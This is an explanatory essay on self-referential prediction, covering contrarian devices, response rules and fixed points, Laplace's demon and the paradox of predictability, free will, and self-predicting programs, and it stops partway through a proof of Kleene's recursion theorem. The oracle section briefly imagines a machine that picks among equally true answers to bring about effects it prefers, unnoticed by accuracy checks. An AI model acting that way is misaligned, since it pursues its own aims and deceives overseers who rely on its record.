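# Self-referential prediction: forecasting an outcome that depends on the forecast, and choosing by simulating each option

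## What is a prediction that affects its own outcome?

A self-referential prediction is a forecast that helps cause or prevent the event it predicts. Election polls, stock tips and rumours about banks can all do this, because people who hear them then vote, trade or withdraw money. An astronomer's forecast of a comet's path does not affect its outcome, because publishing it doesn't move the comet. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied self-referential forecasts, often focusing on people, but a very small machine is enough to show how they work.

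*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a device with a green bulb and a red bulb, only one of which lights at a time, and a button in each colour. A person has to predict which bulb will light at a set moment, and has to give the prediction by pressing the button of that colour. But the green button lights the red bulb and the red button lights the green one, so the prediction is always wrong, even though the person knows exactly how the device works.

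A predictor is a person or machine that makes a forecast. A forecast is announced if it reaches the system it is about and sealed if it does not. A published forecast of a comet's path is sealed because it never reaches the comet, while a forecast about a device is announced if a button press delivers it to the device, even if nobody sees the press. The response rule, written R, gives the outcome that follows each announced forecast, so if the predictor announces p, the outcome is R(p). A fixed point is a forecast p for which R(p) = p, which means it is still right after the predictor announces it. To announce a correct forecast, a predictor has to find a fixed point of R, and some response rules do not have one.

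### The four response rules for two outcomes

With two bulbs there are two possible forecasts, and either outcome can follow each one, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 response rules.

| Response rule | Outcome after "green" | Outcome after "red" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant green | green | green | "green" only |
| Constant red | red | red | "red" only |
| Identity | green | red | both |
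| Negation | red | green | neither |

The constant rules describe ordinary forecasting. If an engineer disconnected the buttons so that a timer alone decided which bulb lights, the predictor could be right or wrong about the result. Under the identity rule, each button lights the bulb of its own colour, so the predictor cannot be wrong. The crossed wires implement negation, in which each button lights the bulb of the other colour.

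A rule can be constant even if announcing the forecast affects the outcome. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the philosopher of science Yotam Harel (2026) imagines a scholar who forecasts how many papers will appear in a field's open journals and publishes the forecast in one of them. This adds one paper to the total whatever number the scholar names, so a scholar who counts the extra paper will get it right. Difficulties arise only when the outcome depends on which forecast the predictor announces.

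No forecast succeeds under negation. If the predictor announces "green", the outcome is R(green) = red, and if it announces "red", the outcome is R(red) = green. Both forecasts are wrong and there is no other button, so R has no fixed point. This holds however knowledgeable, fast or intelligent the predictor is.

A contrarian device is a mechanism that takes in a forecast of its behaviour and then does something else. The philosopher Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such devices are ordinary, since any machine that can turn one of two inputs into one of two outputs can serve as one. Syrakos gives a program of about ten lines that asks its user to predict "true" or "false" and then outputs the opposite.

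A rule for n outcomes has no fixed point if it sends every forecast to an outcome other than the one forecast. Each of the n forecasts then has n − 1 possible outcomes, so (n − 1)ⁿ of the nⁿ rules have no fixed point. This count is sequence *A065440* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). As a share of all rules, it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For n = 2 the share is 1/4, because negation is the only one of the four rules above without a fixed point. For n = 3 it is 8/27, about 30 per cent, and for n = 10 it is about 35 per cent. As n grows, the share approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms.

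These figures count possible rules and don't estimate how often real forecasts run into trouble, because some response rules are much more common in the world than others. Ten outcomes allow ten billion rules, and only ten of those are constant, yet constant rules cover eclipses, tides and many other things people try to forecast. Rules without a fixed point are also easy to build on purpose.

The outcome can also be a quantity. Syrakos imagines a physics exam in which a student holds a pencil one metre above the ground while a timer runs. The student has to predict what the timer will read when the pencil lands, and states the prediction by letting go after that many seconds. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, so a prediction of p seconds leads to a reading of R(p) = p + 0.45. If the student predicts 2 seconds, the pencil lands at 2.45, and changing the prediction to 2.45 makes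 it land at 2.9. The forecast is always 0.45 seconds too low, and it could be right only if the pencil fell infinitely fast.

### What a sealed forecast can do

If the predictor is about to press green on the two-bulb device, an onlooker who knows this and knows the wiring can write "red" on a slip of paper and seal it in an envelope. The red bulb lights, and the onlooker is right. In Ismael's account, a contrarian device is never difficult to predict when someone else supplies the forecast that it takes in. Even the predictor can hold a correct belief, since anyone who has decided to press green and knows the wiring also knows that red will light. Syrakos likewise observes that a user who reads the program's code can foresee its output for either input but cannot make the input and output match. The device is therefore easy to predict, but the predictor cannot announce a correct forecast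 to it. Whether that failure bears on determinism is a separate dispute.

A predictor who has not yet decided which button to press needs to know which button comes next to work out which bulb will light, but the choice of button depends on which bulb will light. Suppose the rule is negation and the predictor starts with "green". R(green) is red, so the forecast changes to "red"; R(red) is green, so it changes back, and the revisions never end. Under a constant rule the same procedure settles after at most one revision, and under the identity rule the first forecast stands. Ismael describes this regress and argues that better information about the past would not end it, because the past affects the bulb only through the forecast.

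A forecaster faces the same problem when people set out to prove the forecast wrong. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin before the other moves. In Harel's version, a scientist names a value, and an agent who has heard the forecast and controls the outcome then picks the actual value. The scientist scores 1 if the values match, and the agent scores 1 if they differ. The agent does better by picking a different value, so the scientist always loses. If the scientist keeps the forecast secret until the agent has picked, the agent doesn't know which value to avoid, and the scientist has a chance of winning. Grunberg and Modigliani doubted that such behavior matters much in practice. Harel is less sure, and suggests that firms under a price cap may hold back supply to discredit the official who forecast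 it, but concedes that this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it.

A predictor facing a contrarian device can avoid error by staying silent or by sealing the forecast, but both options have drawbacks. Staying silent leaves everyone without a forecast. (The response rule doesn't cover silence, so which bulb lights when nobody presses a button depends on some other part of the wiring.) Sealing the forecast keeps it accurate, but then it cannot warn the people it is about, who may need it most. The forecast must also stay secret, and a predictor who bets on it while the agent is watching has already begun to reveal it.

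Another option is to give an answer other than "green" or "red". "The bulb will not match the button I press" is true and may be useful, but it does not name a bulb. Adding a button marked "neither" helps only if the device stays dark when someone presses it. If pressing it lights the green bulb instead, there are three forecasts and still no fixed point. Probabilistic forecasts are a subtler answer of this sort, with their own conditions. Lastly, someone can cut the link between the buttons and the bulbs. This replaces negation with a constant rule and makes a correct announcement possible, but only about a different machine from the original.

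### Two questions for an oracle

Ismael also gives a version without bulbs or wires. An oracle, a machine that displays answers to questions about the universe on a screen, is asked whether the answer it is about to display to this very question is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because the displayed answer is "yes", not "no". If it displays "no", it is wrong because the displayed answer is "no". Both answers are wrong, so the response rule is again negation. In the two-bulb device, a physical process connects the forecast to a later outcome. Here the forecast and the outcome are the same event, and logic alone guarantees that the oracle's answer is wrong.

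If we instead ask the oracle what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. If it displays "green", it is right because "green" is what it displayed. The same is true of "red" or any other word, so every possible answer is a fixed point.

This gives the oracle a freedom it lacks with ordinary questions. Only one date for the next eclipse is correct, but whatever the oracle says it is about to display will be correct. Something other than truth must therefore determine which answer appears. It could be a coin toss, a default setting or a preference. Ismael is interested in the last possibility, in which the oracle picks the answer whose further effects it likes best. Suppose an engineer has connected the screen to a heater that runs when it shows "green" and a fan that runs when it shows "red". Either answer would be true, but only "green" would warm the room.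 People who checked only the oracle's accuracy would find a perfect record, and they could not tell from it whether the oracle had picked at random or in order to run the heater.

### Forecasts that people hear

Forecasts about people can follow any of these rules, but in practice it is much harder to tell which. In July 2011, Los Angeles closed part of the San Diego Freeway for a weekend. More than half a million vehicles use that stretch on a typical summer weekend, according to Access Magazine's *Carmageddon in LA* (2015), and forecasters expected traffic to back up for miles and spill onto local streets. Officials told drivers to stay away, some appealing to civic pride and others warning of gridlock. Most residents stayed home, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (2011) reported, and the gridlock did not happen. The Los Angeles Times' *Carmageddon* described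 unusually light crowds in the beach towns and a freeway that reopened early. The forecast was wrong, but the officials who spread it had wanted to prevent the gridlock.

One weekend of traffic isn't enough to show that the city followed the negation rule, under which the outcome is the opposite of the forecast. The city forecast a jam and the roads stayed clear, which also fits a constant rule under which the roads stay clear whatever anyone forecasts. To tell the two rules apart, we would need to know what drivers would have done if the city had forecast clear roads. A jam seems a fair guess, given the usual traffic, but nobody tried it. The forecast also came with pleas to stay at home, so it may not be the only reason the roads stayed clear. And "jam" and "no jam" are coarse labels, so a forecast of moderate traffic might have come true even after everybody had heard it.

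The best-known example in the other direction is the bank run, a self-fulfilling forecast, meaning one that comes true because someone announced it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), which gave such forecasts their name, tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the withdrawals have made the rumour true. As with the traffic forecast, the outcome alone doesn't show that the forecast caused it, because a bank that fails after such a rumour might have failed anyway. Merton can rule this out because he invented the bank and can stipulate that it was solvent and would have lasted for years, but nobody can do that for a real bank.

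Merton also thought that predictions affect their own outcomes only in human affairs, and gave Halley's comet as the contrast. That seems too narrow, because the two-bulb device responds to forecasts and contains only wires. The comet does not respond because no forecast reaches it. The philosopher Grünbaum made a similar objection in 1956 with the example of a computer that predicts a missile will miss, sends it a correction, and thereby makes its own prediction false. Buck, another philosopher, replied that a missile obeys instructions and holds no beliefs. Harel, who studies how scientific predictions fare once people believe them, keeps the requirement that somebody must believe the forecast and act on it. That is a reasonable way to define a field of study, but it makes no difference to whether an announced forecast can be right, which depends on whether R has a fixed point and not on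 what the responding system is made of.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) offers a test for whether a bank failed because of a rumour or was failing already. The belief was self-fulfilling if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If the bank would have collapsed whatever its depositors thought, their belief only reflected the bank's condition. In the table, the test compares the outcomes in two cells of the same row, which distinguishes the identity rule from the constant rules.

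Researchers can sometimes run this test directly. In one design that Biggs describes, experimenters choose some pupils at random, convince the teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the school year. Another design comes close to comparing an announced forecast with a sealed one. Doctors give a painkiller openly to one group of patients and secretly, through an intravenous drip, to another. The drug is the same, so any extra relief in the first group comes from expecting relief. Biggs treats such results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because it is hard to plant beliefs in people who suspect a trick. In a typical caffeine experiment, the experimenters gave some subjects a placebo and told them so, but a third of these subjects believed they had taken caffeine.

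## Does the contrarian device show that a deterministic world is unpredictable?

A world is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one moment fix its state at every later moment. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of such a world and the position and momentum of every particle in it, and concluded that it could calculate the entire future. Philosophers call this intelligence Laplace's demon. In the 1960s several philosophers began to ask what would happen if the demon had to announce its forecast to a contrarian device, such as the box with two bulbs and crossed wires. The demon seems to know enough to forecast correctly, yet the device seems to make any forecast it receives false.

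This puzzle, the paradox of predictability, comes from four assumptions that cannot all be true:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. A predictor inside the world knows the laws and the world's complete state at some past moment, and can calculate whatever follows from them.
3. A contrarian device exists and works properly.
4. The predictor has to announce its forecast to the device before the device acts.

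Determinism and the predictor's knowledge imply that the forecast is right, while the device and the announcement imply that it is wrong. Any three of these assumptions can hold together, but not all four. For example, if the predictor may keep its forecast secret, the device doesn't prevent it from being right, and if the laws leave the future open, even a predictor that knows everything knowable can be mistaken.

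The main proposals all keep both determinism and the device. Syrakos blames the announcement, because the predictor has to state its forecast through an act that makes the forecast false. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reject a predictor that is part of the world but accept one outside it. Ismael argues that nothing inside the world could know the world's complete state. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst defends Ismael's earlier answer that a predictor with a contrarian device in its future cannot know the laws.

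### The domino table

Syrakos describes a miniature world in which anyone can play the demon. Five dominoes stand in a row, each close enough to topple the next. Beyond the last domino are two slots and a heavy block that fits either one. The block props up the last domino if placed in the near slot, but leaves it room to fall if placed in the far one. Anyone who knows which slot the block is in can predict whether pushing the first domino will make the last one fall.

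The player now has to give the forecast by placing the block. The near slot means "it will fall" and the far slot means "it will stand". The laws of the table allow only two of the four combinations of slot and outcome, near with standing and far with falling, so either forecast will be wrong.

| | Last domino stands | Last domino falls |
|---|---|---|
| Block in near slot (forecast: "fall") | Allowed by the laws | Needed for a correct forecast |
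| Block in far slot (forecast: "stand") | Needed for a correct forecast | Allowed by the laws |

As long as nobody touches the table, its starting state and its laws fix a single outcome, and forecasting is easy. Once the player may move the block, two outcomes are possible, and the player can bring about either. The signalling rule then removes this freedom, because it requires a combination of block position and outcome that cannot occur. Syrakos compares two ways of wording the same task. "Predict whether the last domino will fall, and show your prediction with the block" sounds like something a demon should be able to do, but "Put the block in the near slot and have the domino fall, or put it in the far slot and have the domino stand" is plainly impossible.

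He also makes the point with algebra. The equation x − 1 = 0 has the solution x = 1. Suppose the solver has to report the answer by entering a number p on the right-hand side, which changes the equation to x − 1 = p. The solution is now x = 1 + p, so it changes with every report. A correct report would need p = x, which gives −1 = 0. No report can be correct, even though the original equation is still easy to solve.

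If we swap the labels, so that the near slot means "it will stand" and the far slot means "it will fall", every forecast comes true, although the dominoes, slots and block are unchanged. This supports Syrakos's view that the forecasts fail because of the signalling rule, not because the device has some special power. He notes that with the right rule a pebble or a door knob could be a contrarian device, and so could an atom, if the predictor had to signal which way it will move by pulling it the other way.

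### The predicting computer's three attempts

The player at the domino table interferes from outside, so the starting state of the table was never enough to settle what would happen. Laplace's demon seems different, because if it is part of the world, the state of the world already includes the demon and everything it will do. Syrakos therefore considers an isolated room that contains the domino table and a powerful computer with a mechanical arm. The computer has a description of every molecule in the room, including its own, and software to simulate how they move. It has to forecast whether the last domino will fall and then, shortly before the toppling reaches the end of the row, place the block in the slot that stands for its forecast. Nothing enters the room, so its starting state and the laws of physics determine everything that happens there.

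The obvious method is to simulate the room step by step, working out each moment from the one before. The simulation stalls at the moment when the arm moves, because which slot the arm uses depends on the forecast, and the forecast depends on a later moment that the simulation has not reached.

Engineers often handle circular problems like this by guessing an answer and then correcting it. Suppose the computer first assumes that the domino falls. The simulated arm then puts the block in the near slot and the domino stands, so the computer changes its assumption to "stands". The simulated arm now uses the far slot and the domino falls. The corrections alternate forever, as they did for the undecided person at the two-bulb device.

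The last method treats the room's whole history as one set of equations and solves for every moment at once. If any consistent history contains a correct forecast, this method will find it. (Syrakos sets aside the problem that the computer would have to store all its own future memory, which would arise even without a contrarian device.) If S₀ is the starting state of the room and L is the laws, the state at time t is L(S₀, t). S₀ includes the computer's program, which we can choose freely. But the block and the dominoes obey the same laws whichever program the computer runs, so the final state always has the block near and the domino standing, or the block far and the domino fallen. A correct forecast requires one of the other two combinations, and no choice of S₀ leads to either.

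The forecast and the arm's movement depend on each other. Programming the computer looked easy because the forecast seemed to come first. No possible arrangement of molecules is a computer that both forecasts this domino correctly and signals its forecast by this rule, so the experiment has no possible starting state.

Any program someone installs will still do something definite. If the computer keeps correcting its guess forever, it never moves its arm, so the block stays in its starting slot. An engineer outside the room who knows the program and that slot can easily forecast the last domino.

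### Predicting from inside and from outside

Rummens and Cuypers explain with a few equations why the engineer succeeds where the computer fails. They grant the predictor unlimited precision and computing power, so that its failure cannot come from ignorance or slowness. Let U₀ be the starting state of the world. At a set time, a predictor inside the world prints a forecast P, which is 0 or 1. Later a person or machine performs an action A, which is also 0 or 1. Since the world is deterministic, U₀ fixes both:

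P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀),

where g and h come from the laws. A correct forecast also requires P = A. That makes three equations for two unknowns, and the starting state has already settled both unknowns. They may match or they may not, and determinism does not guarantee either.

A predictor outside the world makes a forecast P* that is not an event in that world. It must satisfy P* = A, where A is the device's action, so there are now three equations for three unknowns and a solution always exists. Suppose, for example, that the inside predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer. The contrarian device then does 1, and the outside predictor can correctly forecast 1. The inside predictor can compute this too, but it cannot print 1 as a correct forecast because the device would then do 0. The device cannot also work out P* and do the opposite, because P* is equal to whatever the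 device does.

When an action A depends on the forecast P, we can write A = f(P), where f is the response rule. A correct forecast must satisfy P = f(P), which makes it a fixed point of f. Rummens and Cuypers trace this equation to a 1970 paper by Landsberg and Evans, which Syrakos considers the clearest analysis of the puzzle so far. Rummens and Cuypers think less of it, because it describes the agent's brain states where a general argument would do. They also say that equations of this kind generally have no solution, and treat a listener who does whatever is forecast as an exception. But most possible response rules have at least one fixed point, which suggests that a solution usually exists. Their equations show that determinism does not guarantee a correct announced forecast, but they do not show that such forecasts are usually impossible.

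An extreme example of successful prediction is the "book of life" that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1968, a complete and correct account of a person's life that the person could read without making it false. He suggested that some deterministic worlds could contain such a book. Much of it would be easy to get right. It could state that the reader's heart will beat tomorrow, which is true whatever the reader thinks of it, and describe choices that the reader is happy to go along with. But a single line that the reader resolves to disprove, and is able to disprove, would make the book false. Every line that affects the reader must still come true after the reader has seen it.

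Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible but dismiss it as a quirk, since the laws do not ensure that the reader's reactions fit the text. That is a fair reason to expect such books to be rare. But Goldman needed only the possibility, which shows that determinism does not stop people from learning their own future. When something does stop them, it is how they respond to what they learn.

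Whether the predictor is inside or outside the system also matters less than the equations suggest. Syrakos's player is outside the domino table but fails because the forecast moves the block. The onlooker who writes "red" and seals the envelope is in the same universe as the two-bulb device, but succeeds because the forecast never reaches the device. Rummens and Cuypers's outside predictor never fails, because nothing it does can affect the world. A predictor inside the world can only come close to that isolation. Rummens and Cuypers point out that gravity has unlimited range, so a computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit also pulls on Jupiter. The pull is far too weak to spoil the forecast. But a predictor that forecast everything would have to gather information from the whole world without disturbing any of it, and they argue that no physical system can do this.

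### Can anything inside the world know its complete state?

Ismael questions the assumption that a predictor inside the world could know the world's complete state. She starts by comparing the problem to time travel, using the philosopher John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives and the switch comes on, so the rocket does not fire. If the rocket does not fire, no probe arrives and the switch stays off, so the rocket fires.

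Connecting an all-knowing predictor to a contrarian device creates a similar loop. The complete state of a deterministic world fixes its future, so the predictor effectively gives information about the future to a machine that will prevent it. Time travel stories avoid contradiction through some accident, as when a man who has gone back to kill his grandfather slips on a banana peel. The world's starting conditions have to be set so that the accident happens. Ismael finds this unsurprising in a world with time travel, but it would be very surprising in an ordinary deterministic world, where the local laws don't restrict the starting conditions in this way. She infers that no predictor of this kind can exist in an ordinary deterministic world.

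For Newton's physics, her reason is that no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because something missing from the list might exert a force. The list fixes the future only if we add that there is nothing else, and a predictor inside the world could collect facts forever without establishing that.

She makes the argument more precise using special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. An event's past light cone is the region of space and time from which something could have affected it. Suppose the device acts at noon and a predictor standing next to it has to announce a forecast at 11:59. If a lamp sixty light-minutes away flashes at 10:59:30, its light arrives at 11:59:30, soon enough to affect the device but too late to inform the forecast. However short the gap between the forecast and the action, the action's past light cone includes events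 that the forecast's does not, so some of what determines the action can't reach the predictor in time.

Not even light could get from the flash to the forecast in time, and in relativity, events separated in this way have no objective order. For observers moving at some speeds, the flash comes after the forecast. Ismael therefore rejects the reply that the flash had already happened and the predictor had merely not seen it yet. She concludes that, for anyone inside the world, its complete state includes matters that are not yet settled, and she calls knowledge of that state "information from the future". The world is still deterministic, because the state across the whole of space at one time fixes everything later. But the events within a predictor's reach at one time need not determine what happens next.

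This is a good reason not to expect a perfect predictor inside the world, but it does not explain why the contrarian device defeats one. Distant flashes make no difference to a box with a sturdy lid. Dorst points out that a device can also tolerate small errors, for example by lighting the green bulb whenever a lever is within a certain range. To forecast such a device, a predictor needs to know only the wiring and roughly where the lever is, not the complete state of the universe, but its announced forecast still fails.

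### Do the two explanations compete?

Syrakos's and Ismael's accounts explain different failures of prediction, although Syrakos treats them as rivals and says that limits on what a predictor can know have nothing to do with the puzzle. Under the rigged rule, even a predictor that knows everything relevant, as the player at the domino table does, cannot announce a correct forecast. Syrakos's account explains this failure and Ismael's does not. Only Ismael's account applies when there is no contrarian device or rigged rule. A predictor inside the world still cannot collect the world's complete state, so determinism does not guarantee that the predictor could foresee everything.

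Ismael's account of the announcement, on which the past affects the bulb only through the forecast, is close to Syrakos's. They still disagree about what kind of puzzle this is. Syrakos thinks it depends on a mind that gives the block or the button a meaning, and that it disappears when we describe the situation in purely physical language. Ismael replies to a similar objection that we can leave out the word "prediction" and still describe a process in which information sufficient to fix an event reaches the past of a machine that prevents that event. The domino room partly supports her, since we can describe its contents in purely physical terms and still ask what will happen. But Syrakos can answer that question, because his equations show that no such arrangement of molecules exists.

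On either account, a contrarian device does not make a deterministic world unpredictable. It prevents a forecast from being correct if the device receives it in time to act against it. An outside observer who keeps their own forecast private can still predict both what the device will do and the predictor's mistake.

### What the puzzle might show about laws

Dorst thinks that Ismael's explanation also fails because a predictor could guess the complete state without knowing it. A predictor that has collected a great many facts might assume that there are no others, and the assumption might be true. He also imagines a world like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules determine whether each cell is occupied at the next step, based on the cells around it. If the grid had clearly labelled edges, an inhabitant might survey all of it and work out its complete state at some past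 moment. If such a predictor applied the right laws to the right state and announced the result to a contrarian device, the forecast should be correct, but the device would make it false. Dorst asks why the predictor's guess must be wrong whenever there is a contrarian device in its future.

Dorst's answer depends on what a law of nature is. On one view, laws exist from the start and make events happen as they do. On the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, laws only summarise everything that ever happens. Dorst compares them to a melody, which consists of the notes a pianist plays and does not make the pianist play them. Suppose someone has to guess the melody, and each guess adds a note to it. If the added note never fits the guess, the guess will always be wrong, even if the guesser is an excellent musician. In the same way, the forecast and the device's response are among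 the events that the laws summarise. If the predictor has the right state and calculates correctly, the finished summary will differ from the one it used. Dorst argues that people who think laws govern events cannot explain the failure this way, because on their view the laws were there all along for the predictor to find.

For this explanation to work, Dorst has to assume that only the present exists, or only the past and present. If future events already exist, the summary does too, and the predictor could guess it. Dorst admits that Humeans rarely combine such a view with their account of laws, and that it may conflict with relativity, the theory from which Ismael draws her argument.

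The explanation is also probably unnecessary. Dorst assumes that the predictor can calculate correctly and then asks which of its other beliefs must be false. The example of the computer in the domino room suggests that the calculation fails instead. The computer had the correct laws and a complete description of its surroundings, but it could not work out the last domino's position because the answer depended on what it would do with the answer. Dorst replies to objections of this kind that a predictor could guess the result of a calculation it could not perform. For the contrarian device, though, that means guessing which bulb will light, and Dorst himself says it is "perfectly obvious" why an announced guess about that cannot be right.

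The same reply works for Dorst's most vivid example. Avi has guessed the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies a contrarian device will do, then feed the result into the device. Dorst argues that Avi's confidence should collapse when she hears of the plan, and that she now has a reason to bake Trey cookies so that he drops it. It seems strange that Trey's plans could count against a guess about the distant past. But Trey is part of the universe that Avi made her guess about, so, like the computer in the room, he has to include himself in the calculation, both doing it and feeding in the result. If her guess is right, he will fail to complete the calculation or make a mistake in it, whether laws govern events or summarise them.

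Dorst is right that explaining why the situation is impossible is better than just saying that it is. He compares the puzzle to that of the unstoppable force and the immovable object, where the useful discovery is that there is no greatest possible force. The room seems to provide this sort of explanation without settling what laws of nature are.

### Does defying a forecast show free will?

Syrakos begins his paper with a proposed proof that people have free will, which he goes on to reject. A computer scans his whole body and predicts that in two minutes he will go to the fridge for something to eat. He reads the prediction, then stays in his chair for an hour and watches videos. It seems that he could not have done this if physical laws had determined his behaviour. Syrakos would like people to have free will, because he hopes that they are more than physical systems. But a mindless device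 made of two bulbs and some crossed wires can defy a forecast just as well. Displaying the forecast also changes what happens in his brain, so a simulation that left out the display simulated a different sequence of events.

Others have hoped to show that free will can exist in a deterministic world. In the 1960s Donald MacKay argued that a person's future brain states are "logically indeterminate" until the moment of choice, because no forecast of them would stay true once the person believed it. Rummens and Cuypers judge that Landsberg and Evans refuted him. MacKay counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true once announced and believed. By that standard, a forecast of "red" sealed in an envelope would not be true even if the red bulb were about to light.

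In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) suggests, more modestly, that our ability to defy any prediction we are told makes us free in a concrete, practical sense, and that deterministic laws do not take this freedom away. Her 2019 paper mostly avoids conclusions about free will, but still maintains that nothing fixes a decision before the person makes it. If anything, the mindless device confirms that the ability to defy predictions is compatible with determinism, since the device is deterministic and has that ability. But it makes the ability look less valuable, because a ten-line program has it too.

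Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, and add that freedom does not require it. If someone forecasts that I will help my neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and I have no reason not to, my helping is no less free because the forecast was right. They think "take-it-or-leave-it control" may matter instead. A person who hears a forecast can, under certain conditions, consider and reject it, for example if they learn that the forecaster is trying to manipulate them. A person might also learn that a forecast rests on a biological urge and decide not to act on that urge.

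This is closer than automatic contradiction to what people usually mean by a free choice, but Syrakos's objection still applies. If we added a switch to the two-bulb device so that it contradicted forecasts only when the switch was on, it too would reject forecasts under certain conditions. Rummens and Cuypers would not object to a mechanism as such, since they assume that human psychology may be one. To distinguish a person from the device, they would have to say what makes some conditions a person's own reasons, and they leave that for later work. Syrakos thinks that people act on reasons that physical causes cannot explain, but he admits that this does not follow from the paradox.

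Dorst finds a link to an older argument about free will. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that in a deterministic world our acts follow from the laws and the distant past, and that since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us. But if laws are summaries of what happens, our acts help make the laws what they are, so it is less clear that the laws are not up to us. This reply depends on that view of laws, and the contrarian device gives the view little support if the puzzle has a simpler solution.

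Dzhafarov, in a review of Syrakos's paper, disputes the conclusion that the paradox has no bearing on free will. He imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether it will move in exactly one hour. The demon knows that it can act against any prediction it makes, which leads to what Dzhafarov calls "predictive paralysis". He grants that Syrakos would be right if this were only a version of the liar paradox, the puzzle posed by sentences such as "This sentence is false", but he holds that the two differ.

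Takács goes further and argues that free will requires the refutation of scientific determinism, and that the paradox shows it is objectively impossible for a physical agent to predict itself. If "scientific determinism" means that the laws fix the future, this impossibility doesn't refute it, because the computer in the domino room cannot predict itself and still follows the laws at every step. If it means that a predictor inside the world could calculate the whole future, the paradox does count against it, but the laws might still fix every choice.

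## Can a machine compute its own output in advance?

The computer in the domino room could not announce a correct forecast because announcing it moved the block. Syrakos argues that it would have failed even under a fair signalling rule, because it had to simulate everything in the room, including itself. Whether he is right depends on what the machine has to predict. Predicting every bit of its future memory is much harder than predicting one output, such as the number it will print in a minute. If the machine's program sets the output to the opposite of the prediction, the prediction will always be wrong.

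### Predicting every bit

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeys classical physics. To calculate its future states, the machine needs a complete description of its present state. But storing the description changes the machine's memory, which makes the description out of date, and storing a correction changes the memory again. Popper compared the problem to that of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind as he writes.

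Syrakos credits Popper with the conclusion and adds an argument about speed. Suppose a machine predicts itself at double speed, so that after t seconds of calculation its memory represents its state at time 2t. At time 2t, its memory will represent its state at 4t. A complete description of the state at 2t therefore includes a description of the state at 4t, which includes one of the state at 8t, and so on. After even a millisecond of calculation, the machine's memory would describe states arbitrarily far in the future. Syrakos concludes that this is impossible, because a finite memory cannot hold infinitely many states and a finite calculation cannot produce them. He exempts only an idle machine, whose state never changes.

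But a simple counter is an exception too. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 000, goes up by one each second until it reaches 111, and then starts again. At time 3 it holds 011. If we drop the first bit, shift the other two one place to the left and put a 0 at the end, we get 110, the counter's state at time 6. At time 5 it holds 101, and the same shift gives 010, its state at time 10. This works at every moment, so the memory at time t represents the state at 2t, and a second shift gives the state at 4t. The counter is not idle, and three bits are enough to represent the endless chain of later states because we can read all of them from the same bits.

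Syrakos can hardly object that the person shifting the bits makes the prediction and the counter doesn't, since he holds that a computer's memory represents the weather only because a person has chosen a rule for reading it. The example also shows what is wrong with the point about infinite information. An isolated deterministic machine with N bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states, so it eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever. Its infinite future therefore has a finite description, and its present state already fixes all of it, so the difficulty is working out that future rather than storing it.

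The part of the argument about work still holds, at least for a machine that has no shortcut. If the machine has to simulate itself one step at a time, each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation never gets ahead of the machine. In practice it falls behind, because simulating one step usually takes many real steps. The counter avoids this because its behaviour is so regular that we can skip the steps in between.

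A computer can also avoid the problem by making a coarse forecast. Weather forecasters do this when they divide the atmosphere into large blocks instead of tracking every molecule of air. Syrakos thinks a computer cannot simplify itself like this, because a single bit can decide which instruction runs next. That is a good objection to forecasts that have to be right about every bit, but most useful forecasts don't have to be. A progress bar predicts when a computer will finish copying a file by dividing the remaining data by the speed so far. An update program can announce that the computer will restart at 3 a.m., and then restart it. Such forecasts sometimes fail, but not because the computer is forecasting itself.

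### Predicting one output early

A program can also predict its exact output before printing it. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time can first use the formula n(n + 1)/2, display "I am going to print 500,500", and then do the slow addition. The forecast is correct, but it is early only because the program does the slow addition unnecessarily, when it could have printed the total as soon as it had used the formula.

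Without a shortcut, the program may never get an answer. For example, a program whose only instruction is to run a copy of itself and print whatever the copy prints will never print anything, because each copy starts another. Yet any answer would have been correct, because the program prints whatever it predicts (the response rule is the identity). Syrakos makes a related complaint, that "predict yourself" is circular and gives a programmer nothing to start from. The instruction is clear enough for a computer to run, but running it produces no prediction.

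### How a program can contain its own code

To run or examine a copy of itself, a program needs its own code. It may seem that no program could contain this, since the program would have to be longer than itself. The trick is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on. Here is an example in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

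Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction, including the quoted part. Programs that print their own code work the same way.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, known as the recursion theorem. Let h be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Then there is a program e that does exactly what h(e) does on every input. The proof is short:

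1. Write s(x, z) for the program we get by taking program x and building the text z into it as its first input. A computer can do this mechanically.
2. Let v be a program that takes two inputs, x and y, works out h(s(x, x)), and runs the resulting program on y.
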